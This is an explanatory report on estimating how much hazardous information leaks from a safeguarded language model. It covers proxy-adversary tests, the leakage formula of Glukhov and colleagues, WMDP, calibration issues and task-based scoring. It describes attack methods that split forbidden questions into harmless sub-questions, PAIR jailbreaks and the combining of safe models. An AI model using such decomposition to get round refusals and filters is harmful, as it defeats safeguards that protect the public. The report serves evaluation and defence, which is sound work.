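# Using a language model as a stand-in attacker to estimate how much safe answers leak

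## Why a second model is used to play the attacker

Companies that deploy large language models train them to refuse certain questions, such as those about making weapons. Many also add filters, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests or replies. Researchers test how well these safeguards keep dangerous information from getting out by using a second language model, called a proxy adversary. It receives the safeguarded model's answers to permitted questions, then attempts the question the safeguarded model is supposed to refuse. If it does better with those answers than without them, the answers have leaked information.

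Harmless answers can together reveal a secret, as the example of a surprise party shows. The guests know that the party will be in Oslo, Seville, Lisbon or Rio de Janeiro, and the host won't say which, but she does answer other questions. She says that the winters there are mild, which rules out Oslo, that people speak Portuguese, which rules out Seville, and that the flight from London, where the guests live, takes under three hours, which rules out Rio. No single answer identifies the city, but a guest who combines all three knows that it is Lisbon.

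### Wanting an output and wanting a fact

*Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of attacker that safety tests had tended to conflate. A security adversary wants the model to produce a forbidden output. Each question has a set of forbidden replies, an attack scores 1 if the reply is in that set and 0 otherwise, and the model is secure only if no input produces a reply in the set. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, are attacks of this kind. An inferential adversary wants to know something and does not care whether the model states it. Its success is a matter of degree, measured by how much the exchange increases its confidence in the forbidden answer.

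The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a forbidden output. It suits the security adversary, and it is the right measure for some harms, such as insults, which do their damage by appearing on the screen. In the party example, though, the success rate would be zero because the host never named the city, even though the guest learned where to fly from her answers to three questions.

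A stricter judge would not fix the count, because a judge who reads each answer separately will correctly find each one acceptable. The judge could read the whole exchange, but to decide whether the answers give the city away, the judge would have to try to work out the city from them, which is what the guest does.

Experiments with real models show the same blind spot. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a secret number to protect. None of 160 direct requests revealed a secret. But decoders trained on a model's replies to unrelated, innocent requests recovered every two-digit secret from two of the models in the best configurations. Unlike in the party example, the clues were statistical traces in the replies rather than facts about the secret. Still, a judge who searched the text for the number would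 have passed every reply. Privacy researchers had already found a similar problem, as Glukhov and colleagues point out. Removing names from a dataset does not make people anonymous if someone can combine the remaining fields.

### Who takes part in the test

The victim model is the safeguarded model whose answers are being tested. The proxy adversary, or proxy for short, first attempts the forbidden question using only what it already knows. Its performance on this attempt is the baseline. The victim model then answers a series of sub-questions, each acceptable by itself. The proxy receives the transcript (the sub-questions and the victim's answers) and attempts the forbidden question again. This second attempt is the aggregation step. Leakage is the gain over the baseline that is due to the victim's answers.

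The baseline has to be subtracted because the attacker might have reached the right answer without any help from the safe answers. For example, a guest who had glimpsed the host's boarding pass would already know the host was flying to Lisbon, so her correct guess wouldn't show that the host's remarks about the weather had given it away.

The target attacker, the real person or system whose gain the tester is worried about, never appears in the experiment. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety evaluations, gives the example of a small group with at most an undergraduate degree in science or engineering and about $15,000 to spend. A language model trained on a large part of the written internet resembles that group in very few ways.

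### What a model offers that people do not

The argument for using a model as the attacker predates the interest in leakage. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) noted that paying people to write test questions is expensive, which limited the number and variety of failures found. ("Red teaming" means attacking a system to find its faults.) They had one model write half a million questions for a chatbot and used a classifier to mark the replies. About 3.7% of the questions, more than 18,000, drew an offensive reply. The study looked only for forbidden outputs, so it dealt only with security adversaries, but the argument from cost also applies to measuring leakage. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), which relied on crowdworkers, describes the manual approach as expensive and possibly slow at scale.

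Leakage tests need even more runs, because the attacker must attempt every forbidden question once before the transcript and once after it. Glukhov and colleagues used 744 forbidden questions, four victim models and three proxies. Testing every combination would take 8,928 attacks. By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave its human participants up to 13 hours on the tasks.

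Using people as attackers also makes the test hard to repeat. A person who has read one victim model's answers cannot forget them before reading another's, so comparing two victims, or one victim with and without a filter, requires new people each time. A model attacker starts every run from the same state. Other laboratories can also rerun the test if they can still get the model, but commercial models may become unavailable. Fairoze and colleagues had to leave two models out of their later experiments because their provider, xAI, had retired them.

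Testing with human volunteers is also hazardous because a leakage test gets its clearest positive result when the participant learns the forbidden answer, and researchers can't make a volunteer forget it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) says that researchers must watch participants directly during such work, partly for safety. Using a model as the attacker avoids teaching anyone the answer, but it leaves a transcript on disk that is sensitive if the leakage was real.

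These are good reasons to run the test with a model, but they don't show that the model's gain matches any other attacker's. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) measured the gain on a set of biology questions with GPT-5 as the victim model. The gain was 0.00 when Qwen3-235B played the attacker and 0.37 when Llama-3.1-405B did. Part of the gap arose because Llama refused many of the questions at the baseline and so started from a low score. Still, a reader who saw only the first number would have a very different idea of how much GPT-5 gives away from a reader who saw only the second.

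Work on models as substitutes for human subjects suggests a similar caution. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) replaced human responses with model responses in a behavioural experiment. Some models reproduced the existence and direction of the effects, while others exaggerated or distorted their size. Because a leakage estimate is a claim about size, anyone using one has to ask when the proxy's gain is a reliable measure of the target attacker's gain.

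### A test of hazardous knowledge that is itself a stand-in

Scoring the proxy requires forbidden questions with known right answers. Glukhov and colleagues took theirs from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) built as a public measure of hazardous knowledge. Each question has four options, one of them correct. The conference version of their paper, *The WMDP Benchmark*, has 3,668 questions: 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity.

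The benchmark's name includes "proxy" because its questions stand in for truly dangerous ones. Publishing the dangerous ones would have helped the people the benchmark is meant to guard against, so Li and colleagues wrote questions about knowledge that leads to, is closely related to, or is a component of dangerous knowledge, and removed any that experts flagged as sensitive. They then used 122 of the removed biology questions as a check. Two models scored about as well on these private questions as on the public ones, before and after the researchers trained hazardous knowledge out of the models. This is decent evidence that scores on the public questions are a good guide to scores on the sensitive ones, though it covers two models and one subject.

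A model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, as Li and colleagues note, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) still uses the chemistry questions but adds that the test does not show whether a model would give hazardous help in conversation. A leakage estimate based on WMDP therefore uses multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and a proxy model as a stand-in for the target attacker.

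Many models that might serve as the proxy can already answer most of the questions correctly without seeing any replies from the victim model. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports that four openly available models scored between 78% and 86% on the biology questions and between 65% and 77% on chemistry. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gives expert baselines of 60.5% for biology and 43.3% for chemistry.

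Some of the proxy's score comes from clues in the answer options rather than from knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed the biology questions that all three of its test models got right from the options alone, leaving 868 of 1,273. If the models had guessed blindly and independently, all three would have been right on about 20 questions, not 405. A proxy that can spot the odd option out therefore has a high baseline on such questions.

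### Probability, bits and entropy

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. To test it on a multiple-choice question, a researcher writes out the question and options, ends the prompt where the answer letter belongs, and reads off the probabilities of A, B, C and D. The letter with the highest probability counts as the model's answer. Random guessing scores 25%. The probability on the correct letter is more informative than the answer alone, because a model can choose that letter with a probability of 0.30 or 0.95. Researchers often call this probability the model's belief, and this report uses the word only in that sense.

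Reading letters this way also avoids the proxy's own refusals. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, gave two small models WMDP questions with and without the answer options. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice form, even on questions they usually refused in open form, and they answered those questions about as accurately as the rest. This is a defect of the format when testing whether a model's safety training works, but it is convenient when measuring what a proxy can work out.

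Probabilities become easier to compare after taking logarithms. The surprise of an outcome with probability *p* is log₂(1/*p*), in units called bits. An outcome with probability 1/2 carries 1 bit of surprise, one with probability 1/4 carries 2 bits, and a certain outcome carries none. For a guest who divides her belief evenly among the cities still possible, the party looks like this:

| What the guest has heard | Cities left | Probability of Lisbon | Surprise at Lisbon |
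|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0.25 | 2.00 bits |
| Climate | 3 | 0.33 | 1.58 bits |
| Climate and language | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 bit |
| Climate, language and flight time | 1 | 1.00 | 0 bits |

The three answers removed 0.42, 0.58 and 1.00 bits, which add up to the 2 bits she lacked at the start. The gains add up because logarithms turn the multiplication of probabilities into addition. The total for the whole exchange is fixed, but each answer's share depends on the order of the questions. If she had asked about the language first, that answer would have removed a full bit, and the climate answer would then have removed nothing, since Lisbon and Rio both have mild winters.

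The total also equals the logarithm of the ratio between the probability afterwards and the probability before: log₂(1.00/0.25) = 2. The privacy paper *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (2024) defines leakage in the same form, as the logarithm of the ratio between an attacker's chance of guessing a private attribute with the released information and the chance without it.

Entropy is the average surprise a person should expect, given her own probabilities. It equals the sum of each option's surprise multiplied by its probability. Four equally likely cities give 2 bits. If she instead assigns them probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy falls to about 1.36 bits because she favors one city. Ten equally likely digits give 3.32 bits.

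Someone with low entropy is sure of her answer but may still be wrong. A guest who misheard the host might put 0.97 on Rio and 0.01 on each of the other cities. Her entropy is only 0.24 bits, but her surprise on landing in Lisbon would be 6.64 bits, far more than if she had heard nothing. Researchers who know the right answers can avoid mistaking confidence for accuracy by averaging the surprise at the right answer over many questions, which is called cross-entropy. Fairoze and colleagues score their decoders this way. A perfect decoder gets 0 bits per digit, one that gives every digit equal probability gets 3.32, and one that is confidently wrong often enough scores above that.

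## How a change in the proxy's belief is turned into a leakage score

A leakage test has to turn the proxy's two attempts at the forbidden question into one number. In an early draft of *A False Sense of Safety*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) defined leakage as a change in belief but found it hard to estimate, so they had a model grade summaries of the victim's answers for relevance. But a text can be on topic without teaching the reader anything. For the published version they switched to multiple-choice questions, which let them use the probabilities the proxy gave each option as its belief.

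### From the forbidden question to the transcript

In the published procedure, the tester shows the proxy the forbidden question with its options and records the probability it gives the correct letter, p_before. The proxy then writes up to three sub-questions and sends each one to the victim model in a separate conversation. Filters check the sub-questions and the replies, and if a filter flags either one, the proxy receives no answer. From each reply it receives, the proxy extracts anything relevant to the forbidden question and adds it to the transcript. It then reads the transcript and writes a second set of sub-questions. Finally, the tester shows the proxy the forbidden question again with the full transcript and records the new probability, p_after.

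The second round helps because its sub-questions can build on the answers from the first. Once a guest learns that people in the party's city speak Portuguese, only Lisbon and Rio remain, so she knows to ask about the flight time.

The proxy writes sub-questions, extracts the useful part of each reply, and aggregates the extracts into an answer. Glukhov and colleagues used the same model for all three tasks, with separate instructions for each. The tasks require different skills, and a failure in any of them lowers the final score. For example, a guest might ask only about the menu, ask the right questions but write down only the weather, or collect all three facts and still guess Rio. The score would be low in each case, even though the host was equally willing to reveal the city.

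The score can also be too high. During extraction, the proxy sees the forbidden question and its options alongside the victim's reply. It is told to copy or lightly paraphrase the reply and add nothing. If it adds information of its own, the score will count that information as leaked by the victim. Breaking a question into parts may also help the proxy even without the victim's replies. Subtracting the baseline does not remove this benefit, because the proxy answers the baseline question without intermediate steps. A tester could measure the benefit by having the proxy answer its own sub-questions, without the victim, and seeing how much it improves.

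### Three scores for the same change

The simplest score is the change in accuracy, which is the share of questions the proxy gets right after reading the transcript minus the share it got right before. It is easy to understand, but it misses changes in confidence that leave the top answer the same. For example, if the probability the proxy gives the correct answer rises from 0.55 to 0.95, the proxy has learned a good deal but its accuracy has not changed.

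The log ratio, ln(p_after / p_before), does register such changes. It is the drop in surprise from the party example, measured in nats (about 1.44 bits each) because it uses natural logarithms.

Glukhov and colleagues rejected the log ratio because it depends only on proportions. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 is a ninefold increase, and so is a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, but in the second case the attacker still has almost no idea of the answer. They therefore multiplied the log ratio by the final probability and called the result impermissible information leakage:

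leakage = p_after × ln(p_after / p_before)

The table compares the three scores on single questions. The two rows marked with an asterisk come from a real biology question in the study. The proxy initially gave the right letter a probability of 0.10 and a wrong one 0.84. The probability of the right letter rose to 0.985 with sub-questions and to 0.80 with a jailbreak.

| p_before | p_after | Answer before and after | Log ratio (nats) | Leakage (nats) |
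|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | wrong, then right | 2.20 | 1.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | wrong both times | 2.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | 0.985* | wrong, then right | 2.29 | 2.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.80* | wrong, then right | 2.08 | 1.66 |
| 0.55 | 0.95 | right both times | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | wrong both times | −1.61 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.001 | wrong both times | −5.52 | −0.01 |

When the victim's answers mislead the proxy, as in the last two rows, the log ratio falls steeply but the leakage score barely drops below zero. The score even returns towards zero as the proxy is misled further, because the final probability that multiplies the logarithm is shrinking. The lowest possible score is −p_before/e, which occurs when the proxy's probability falls to about 37% of its starting value. A proxy that starts at 0.25 can therefore score between −0.09 and 1.39.

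Glukhov and colleagues wanted some asymmetry of this kind. They saw no reason to count it as a failure of the safeguards when an attacker becomes sure of a wrong answer, since a company trying to keep a fact secret needn't worry about that. This is reasonable for one question, but when a tester averages over many questions, gains and losses that should cancel no longer do.

Suppose a transcript contains nothing useful but still changes the proxy's probabilities at random. On half the questions, its probability for the right letter rises from 0.25 to 0.45, and on the other half it falls to 0.05. The average probability is still 0.25, so the transcript has not helped overall. But the rises score 0.26 and the falls −0.08, so the average leakage is 0.09. (The log ratio is biased the other way and averages −0.51.) Any random disturbance that leaves the average probability unchanged raises the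 average leakage score, because the formula curves upwards. A tester can estimate how much of a score is noise by giving the proxy transcripts from other questions.

Multiplying by the final probability also means that the scores of successive answers no longer add up to the score of the whole exchange. In the party example, the guest's probability for Lisbon went from 0.25 to 0.33, then to 0.50 and then to 1. The three answers leak 0.10, 0.20 and 0.69 nats when scored separately, a total of 0.99, but the whole exchange leaks 1.39 nats. A tester who scores each reply separately and adds the scores will report less leakage than one who scores the full transcript of the same conversation.

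*Beyond Jailbreaking* (2025), which tests whether AI agents keep personal data private, uses the change in belief differently. In one scenario, an adversary model talks to an agent that is making an insurance claim and tries to work out the patient's mental health conditions. The study tracks the adversary's belief before and after the conversation, but it counts a success only when the adversary's confidence passes a threshold. With the threshold at 0.9, the adversary succeeded 70% of the time, and its prediction was correct every time a leak occurred. A threshold gives a result that is easier to explain than an average in nats, but it leaves out anything the adversary learned without reaching the threshold.

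### The experiment and its results

Glukhov and colleagues applied their formula to 126 biology, 283 chemistry and 335 cybersecurity questions from the WMDP benchmark. They chose questions that at least one of two safety filters, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, classed as unsafe, so the filters would have stopped an attacker who asked these questions directly.

Three small models served as the proxy: Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-2407. Two of the four victims were ordinary chat models, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The other two were versions of the 70B Llama model with extra protection, one from DeRTa, a form of refusal training, and the other from RMU, an unlearning method meant to remove hazardous knowledge. The proxy could send the victim at most six messages per question, in two rounds of three. Every model used greedy decoding,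 always choosing the most probable next token, so chance did not affect the wording of the replies.

The study left out any question on which the proxy's initial entropy was 0.25 or less, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.97 on one letter if entropy is in bits. Glukhov and colleagues used this filter to reflect realistic use and remove outliers. An attacker who is already sure of the answer has little reason to ask for help. A proxy this confident is also usually right, so the transcript can add almost nothing, since going from 0.97 to certainty scores only 0.03.

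But the entropy filter depends only on the proxy's confidence, so it also removes questions on which the proxy is confidently wrong. The guest who misheard the host and put 0.97 on Rio had an entropy of 0.24 bits, just under the limit. If the host's answers had then moved her from 0.01 to 0.90 on Lisbon, her score would have been 4.05 nats, twice that of a guest who started at 0.1. It is fair to exclude such cases because a few can dominate an average, but they are also cases in which the attacker learned a great deal from the victim. The filter also affects comparisons between proxies, because it uses each proxy's own probabilities and so may leave them with different sets of questions.

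Glukhov and colleagues compared their sub-questions with PAIR, a jailbreak method in which an attacking model keeps rewriting a prompt until the victim gives a reply that answers the question. They adapted PAIR so that the same proxy read the victim's replies and attempted the forbidden question again, which let them score both attacks with the same formula. The sub-questions leaked more on average than PAIR did, set off the filters less often, and took less time.

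The published version shows these results as charts. In an October 2024 preprint, Glukhov and colleagues reported numbers for an earlier form of the experiment, which used two proxies, smaller sets of biology and chemistry questions, and a single safety filter. The ranges are standard errors.

| Proxy | Subject | Leakage with sub-questions | Leakage with PAIR | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
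| Mistral-7B | Biology | 0.95 ± 0.22 | 0.43 ± 0.12 | 0.034 |
| Mistral-7B | Chemistry | 0.48 ± 0.10 | 0.32 ± 0.12 | 0.317 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Biology | 0.59 ± 0.09 | 0.28 ± 0.06 | 0.0055 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chemistry | 0.38 ± 0.05 | 0.16 ± 0.04 | 0.0004 |

Sub-questions did better than PAIR in all four comparisons, but for Mistral on chemistry the difference could easily be due to chance. Glukhov and colleagues suggested that PAIR lags because its prompt has two conflicting goals, getting past the filter and drawing a clear answer to a question the filter is meant to block. With sub-questions, the proxy can learn something useful from every reply.

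It is hard to tell how much a proxy with a score of 0.95 has learned, partly because the paper doesn't give the base of its logarithm. A proxy that starts at a probability of 0.25 would have to reach 0.81 to score 0.95 with natural logarithms, but only 0.67 with base 2. The 0.95 is also an average over questions with very different starting points, and a few large jumps could account for much of it. The standard error of 0.22 suggests that the scores were widely spread. Leakage scores would be easier to interpret if they were reported with the probabilities before and after.

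The published study also reports a success rate, which is the share of the proxy's initially wrong answers that became right after the attack. The rate is more intuitive than nats, but it leaves out the questions that went from right to wrong. A proxy that ignored the transcript and guessed again at random would turn a quarter of its wrong answers into right ones. The change in accuracy avoids this problem because it subtracts the losses from the gains.

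Glukhov and colleagues' most puzzling result is that the sub-question attack kept its performance against the victim that had undergone unlearning. Unlearning had cut that victim's own score on the WMDP biology questions from 81.9% to 44.2%, and on the cybersecurity questions from 56.2% to 29.9%, not far above guessing. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 82.4% to 76.0%. The sub-questions may have called on ordinary scientific knowledge, which the unlearning mostly left alone. If so, an attacker could rebuild the removed knowledge from what remains, which would be a serious finding about unlearning. But some of the proxy's gain may have come from working through the question in steps, with little help from the victim. The experiment as described can't separate these explanations.

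Biology questions leaked more than chemistry or cybersecurity questions. Glukhov and colleagues tried to explain the gap by difficulty, using the proxy's initial entropy as a rough measure of how hard a question was. Proxies gained less on questions where they started with higher entropy. Predictions based on this pattern were within 0.04 of the average scores for some subjects, but were off by 0.1 for biology.

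The choice of proxy also affected the scores considerably. Mistral-7B, the smallest of the three, generally extracted the most information. Glukhov and colleagues warn that the proxies' scores are hard to compare because the proxies have different abilities and start from different probabilities, so this result doesn't show that Mistral-7B is the best at interpreting the answers. Under the formula, a proxy that goes from 0.1 to 0.9 scores 1.98, nearly four times the 0.53 scored by one that goes from 0.5 to 0.9.

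All of these models date from 2024, and the proxies are small even for that year. Glukhov and colleagues expected models with better reasoning to extract significantly more from capable victims. Their figures are best read as showing that the method can detect leakage, and they give little idea of how much a current model would leak to a current attacker.

### When the sub-questions are poor

The score is meant to measure what an attacker can piece together from harmless answers. Glukhov and colleagues read through the failed attacks and found that many of the sub-questions could not have tested this.

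Some sub-questions lacked the context that the victim needed. For example, many of the cybersecurity questions ask what a given piece of code will print. The proxy asked about the values of variables in the code but did not include the code itself, so the victim replied that it couldn't see any code. That reply contains nothing useful, so the score is close to zero. The victim's safeguards don't explain this low score, because the victim never had a chance to leak anything.

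Other questions from the proxy simply repeated the forbidden one. This happened more often in chemistry, where the answer to many questions is a single fact that can't be broken into simpler ones. If a filter blocks the repeated question, the proxy gains nothing. If the question gets through and the victim answers it, the proxy scores highly without piecing anything together, because the victim has stated the forbidden fact directly. An ordinary count of forbidden outputs could have caught this. The leakage score does not distinguish this failure from a real inference from harmless answers, although the two need different fixes. A better filter would help with the repeated question but would do little about answers that are each acceptable on their own.

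A tester can deal with both problems by reading a sample of the sub-questions, or having another model sort them, and reporting the scores separately. The average over the remaining sub-questions would better reflect the risk the test is meant to measure.

### Whether the probability of a letter is a belief

Everything so far assumes that the probability of the right letter is the proxy's belief in the right answer. The formula works only if this is roughly true, because it uses the size of the probabilities as well as their order. Research on language models gives three reasons for caution.

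The first is calibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days to which she gives a 70% chance of rain. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six models on MMLU before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests rather than merely continue text. They compared the probability each model gave to each option letter with how often that option was right. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average gap between probability and accuracy rose from 6.6 percentage points before tuning to 16.7 points after tuning with the usual chat format, even though the tuned version answered more questions correctly. Across the six models, the gap grew by 15.8 points on average.

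The tuned Llama is one of the proxies in the leakage study. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested three versions of an earlier Mistral-7B, a model family that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not test. The version trained on pairs of better and worse replies was significantly miscalibrated, while the original model and a version trained only on example replies were better calibrated. A tester who wants meaningful probabilities might therefore prefer an untuned model, but an untuned model is worse at following the instructions for writing sub-questions. The tester could instead use a tuned model to collect the transcript and an untuned one to read it.

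Overconfidence can distort the score in either direction. Suppose a well-calibrated proxy would raise its probability for the correct letter from 0.25 to 0.60, which scores 0.53. An overconfident proxy that first favours a wrong letter might go from 0.05 to 0.95 on the same evidence and score 2.80. If the proxy's first guess is correct, though, overconfidence can lower the score, because the probability starts higher and has less room to rise. A move from 0.40 to 0.70 scores 0.39, but an overconfident proxy might instead move from 0.80 to 0.97, which scores 0.19.

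Asking the proxy to state its confidence does not help. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give a percentage for each option, the average gap was 51 points. The letter probabilities are also flawed, but their gap is much smaller.

The second problem is that the order of the options affects the answer. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 models on the same questions with the options rotated, so that each option appeared once under each letter. The models included Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-Nemo, two of the proxies in the leakage study. On questions with at least three options, accuracy varied by an average of 16.7 percentage points depending on which letter held the right answer. Answers changed mostly on questions where the model's top two options were close in probability. The entropy filter in the leakage study removes the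 questions on which the proxy is most confident, so the remaining questions are more likely to have this problem.

The proxy's letter preference still affects the score even with a baseline. A proxy with no information about the answer that gives A twice the weight of any other letter starts with a probability of 0.40 on A and 0.20 on each of the others. If the transcript then raises the probability of the right answer to 0.95, the score is 0.82 when that answer is A and 1.48 when it is D, even though the victim leaked the same information in both cases.

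Ok and colleagues estimated each model's preference for each letter and divided it out, which reduced the variation in accuracy from 16.7 to 9.6 points. Asking each question in its original order and in reverse, then combining the probabilities, reduced it to 8.2 points, and using both methods reduced it to about 5. However, the reversal method made answers more stable partly because models chose the same wrong option in both orders. *SCOPE* (2025) cites work that found models less sensitive to position when researchers read the answer from the generated text, but this gives the tester only a letter, not the probability that the leakage formula requires. Running every question in all four rotations and averaging the scores is probably safest, though it takes four times as many model runs.

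The third problem is how models respond to evidence. Under Bayes' theorem, the odds between two possibilities should change in proportion to how much better one of them predicts the evidence. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, checked whether models follow this rule. In one example, they measured the odds a model assigned to a speaker's favourite author being Jane Austen rather than William Shakespeare. They then added that the speaker preferred reading "social observers" and measured the odds again. To calculate the change that Bayes' theorem required, they separately measured how strongly the model associated that remark with each author.

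The models' beliefs moved in the right direction in about 64% to 76% of cases, with larger models doing better, but every model's beliefs moved too little. In the ten models for which Imran and colleagues gave figures, the typical change was 30% to 48% of what the model's own associations implied. For the untuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, it was 46%.

A proxy with this habit would greatly understate leakage. Suppose the victim's answers should raise a reader's belief from 0.25 to 0.90. A proxy that moves only 46% as far in log odds ends at about 0.60 and scores 0.53, less than half the 1.15 that a reader who followed Bayes' theorem would get.

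There are reasons not to apply this correction directly to the leakage study. Imran and colleagues tested only untuned models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and used short remarks about preferences as evidence rather than explanations of facts. They suspect the models moved too little partly because the remarks were much less probable as text than the authors' names. They also say it is unclear whether the probability of a string of tokens reflects the belief that would guide a model's actions.

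Longer transcripts may be even harder for the proxy to use well. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) tracked what models believed about their opponents in games and found that their updates moved further from Bayes' theorem as the interaction went on. Six short extracts are probably too little text for this to matter much, but in a test with hundreds of sub-questions, the proxy could start to gain less from each new answer because it updated poorly, even though the victim was still leaking information.

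These problems affect a score for a single victim more than a comparison made with the same proxy. Glukhov and colleagues used one proxy to compare sub-questions with PAIR, so both attacks had the same starting probabilities and letter preferences. Their finding that sub-questions leaked more is therefore fairly secure. If a company reported that its model leaked 0.3 nats, a reader would need to know the proxy, its probabilities before and after, and the order of the options to judge whether that was a little or a lot.

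## Scoring completed tasks instead of beliefs

The leakage score described above needs a list of options with one right answer, so that the tester can measure the probability the proxy gives that answer. Many forbidden requests have no such list. An attacker may want a working program or a persuasive message, and there are countless ways to write either. For requests like these, researchers score the finished product or its effects.

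In the party example, the tester would check whether the guest turns up at the door instead of asking her to pick one of four cities. This is closer to what the host cares about, but a guest may work out that the city is Lisbon and still miss her flight.

### Whether the proxy completes the task

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) ran an early study of this kind, *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. They paired a capable model that refuses harmful requests (the victim) with a weaker model that usually complies (the proxy). An attack succeeded if the final output passed a yes-or-no test, such as whether a program runs and contains a particular security flaw. For some tasks, a person divided the work between the two models in advance. For others, the proxy proposed harmless related tasks, the victim solved them, and the proxy then attempted the forbidden task with those solutions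 for reference.

Jones and colleagues compared the pair with two baselines. In one, a single model attempted the whole task in one request. In the other, a single model did all the steps, including those the victim would otherwise have done. The second baseline controls for the effect of working in steps, and the belief-based experiment had no such control. The table gives some of the success rates, in percent.

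| Task | Proxy and victim | Victim alone | Proxy alone, one request | Proxy alone, in steps | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a planted flaw | Llama 2 70B, Claude 3 Opus | 0.0 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 42.7 |
| Code with a planted flaw | Mistral 7B, Claude 3 Opus | 0.0 | 24.3 | 17.0 | 49.7 |
| Hacking scripts | Mixtral 8x7B, Claude 3 Opus | 1.5 | 10.8 | 8.5 | 21.5 |
| Explicit images in unrealistic settings | Stable Diffusion 1.5, DALL-E 3 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 30.0 |
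| Manipulative tweets, one simulated reader | Mistral 7B, Claude 3 Opus | 0.0 | 47.3 | 68.0 | 71.7 |
| Manipulative tweets, two simulated readers | Mistral 7B, Claude 3 Opus | 0.0 | 17.7 | 25.3 | 33.7 |

In the first row, the victim clearly made the difference, since Llama 2 70B almost never succeeded without it. For the tweets aimed at one reader, most of the rise from 47.3% to 71.7% came from working in steps, which got the proxy to 68.0% without the victim. The remaining 3.7 points are about the size of their standard error, so they could easily be due to chance. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* subtracts the one-request baseline in its measure of uplift. A tester who had only that baseline would have credited the victim with 24 points.

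A success rate also combines what the proxy learned from the victim with what the proxy can do itself. In the code task, the victim wrote a sound program and the proxy only had to alter it, so the victim contributed work more than secret information. The proxy's own refusals also affect the rate. With Claude 3 Opus as the victim, Llama 2 13B succeeded 4.0% of the time and the smaller Llama 2 7B succeeded 10.0% of the time. The larger model had refused about 84% of the requests and the smaller one 45%. Across the five proxies, adding the same victim raised the success rate by 4 to 39 points over the proxy working alone in steps.

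One way to make such gains easier to interpret is to give the scale a top as well as a bottom. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, trained open models on a safeguarded model's harmless answers about chemistry. They then measured how far this closed the gap between the open model and a frontier model without restrictions:

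share recovered = (score after training − score before) / (unrestricted model's score − score before)

The attack recovered about 40% of the gap. This percentage is more informative than the raw gain in points, but to calculate it the tester needs access to an unrestricted frontier model, which few people outside AI companies have.

A success rate is only as reliable as the method used to judge success. Jones and colleagues labelled the images themselves, in shuffled order and without knowing which method had produced each one. They used GPT-4 to judge the code and scripts because paying experts to label 12,000 outputs would have cost too much, and some of the researchers struggled to judge the code without a model's help. For the tweets, GPT-4 simulated the readers using the histories of fake accounts from a Russian disinformation operation, so the success rate doesn't measure how real readers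 would respond.

Jones and colleagues argue that a judge's mistakes should affect single models and pairs alike, and that a jump from 3% to 43% is too large to be an artefact. The argument from size is persuasive for the largest gains. The argument that mistakes affect both alike is weaker, because GPT-4 judged the programs by reading them. Code based on a stronger model's work may look more professional even if it doesn't run, and a judge swayed by appearance would favour the pairs.

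### Which victim's answers are more useful

A judge may find it easier to compare two texts than to decide whether either would work. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases its test on this idea. The test used 600 harmful goals, 50 from each of 12 areas. A proxy model, a version of Qwen2.5-14B altered so that it does not refuse, wrote five sub-questions for each goal. Every victim model answered the same sub-questions in separate conversations. The proxy then combined each victim's answers into a final text, with instructions to add nothing of its own.

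Only the victim changed from run to run, and there were eight victims: three sizes of Qwen3, three sizes of Gemma3, DeepSeek-Chat and GPT-5.2. Four model judges saw the goal and two texts, labelled only A and B, and chose the text that gave more practical help or called a tie. A victim won a comparison if at least three judges preferred its text. Liao and colleagues left the remaining comparisons out of the win rates and reported how many there were.

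Within the Qwen and Gemma families, larger victims tended to win. The same proxy wrote every text, so the judges could not simply prefer one victim's style. DeepSeek-Chat did comparatively badly, probably because it refused 11.1% of the sub-questions outright. GPT-5.2 refused only 1.8% outright, but in another 19.2% of its answers it declined part of the request while still giving something useful. It remained competitive, so counting refusals would have been a poor way to measure how much its answers helped.

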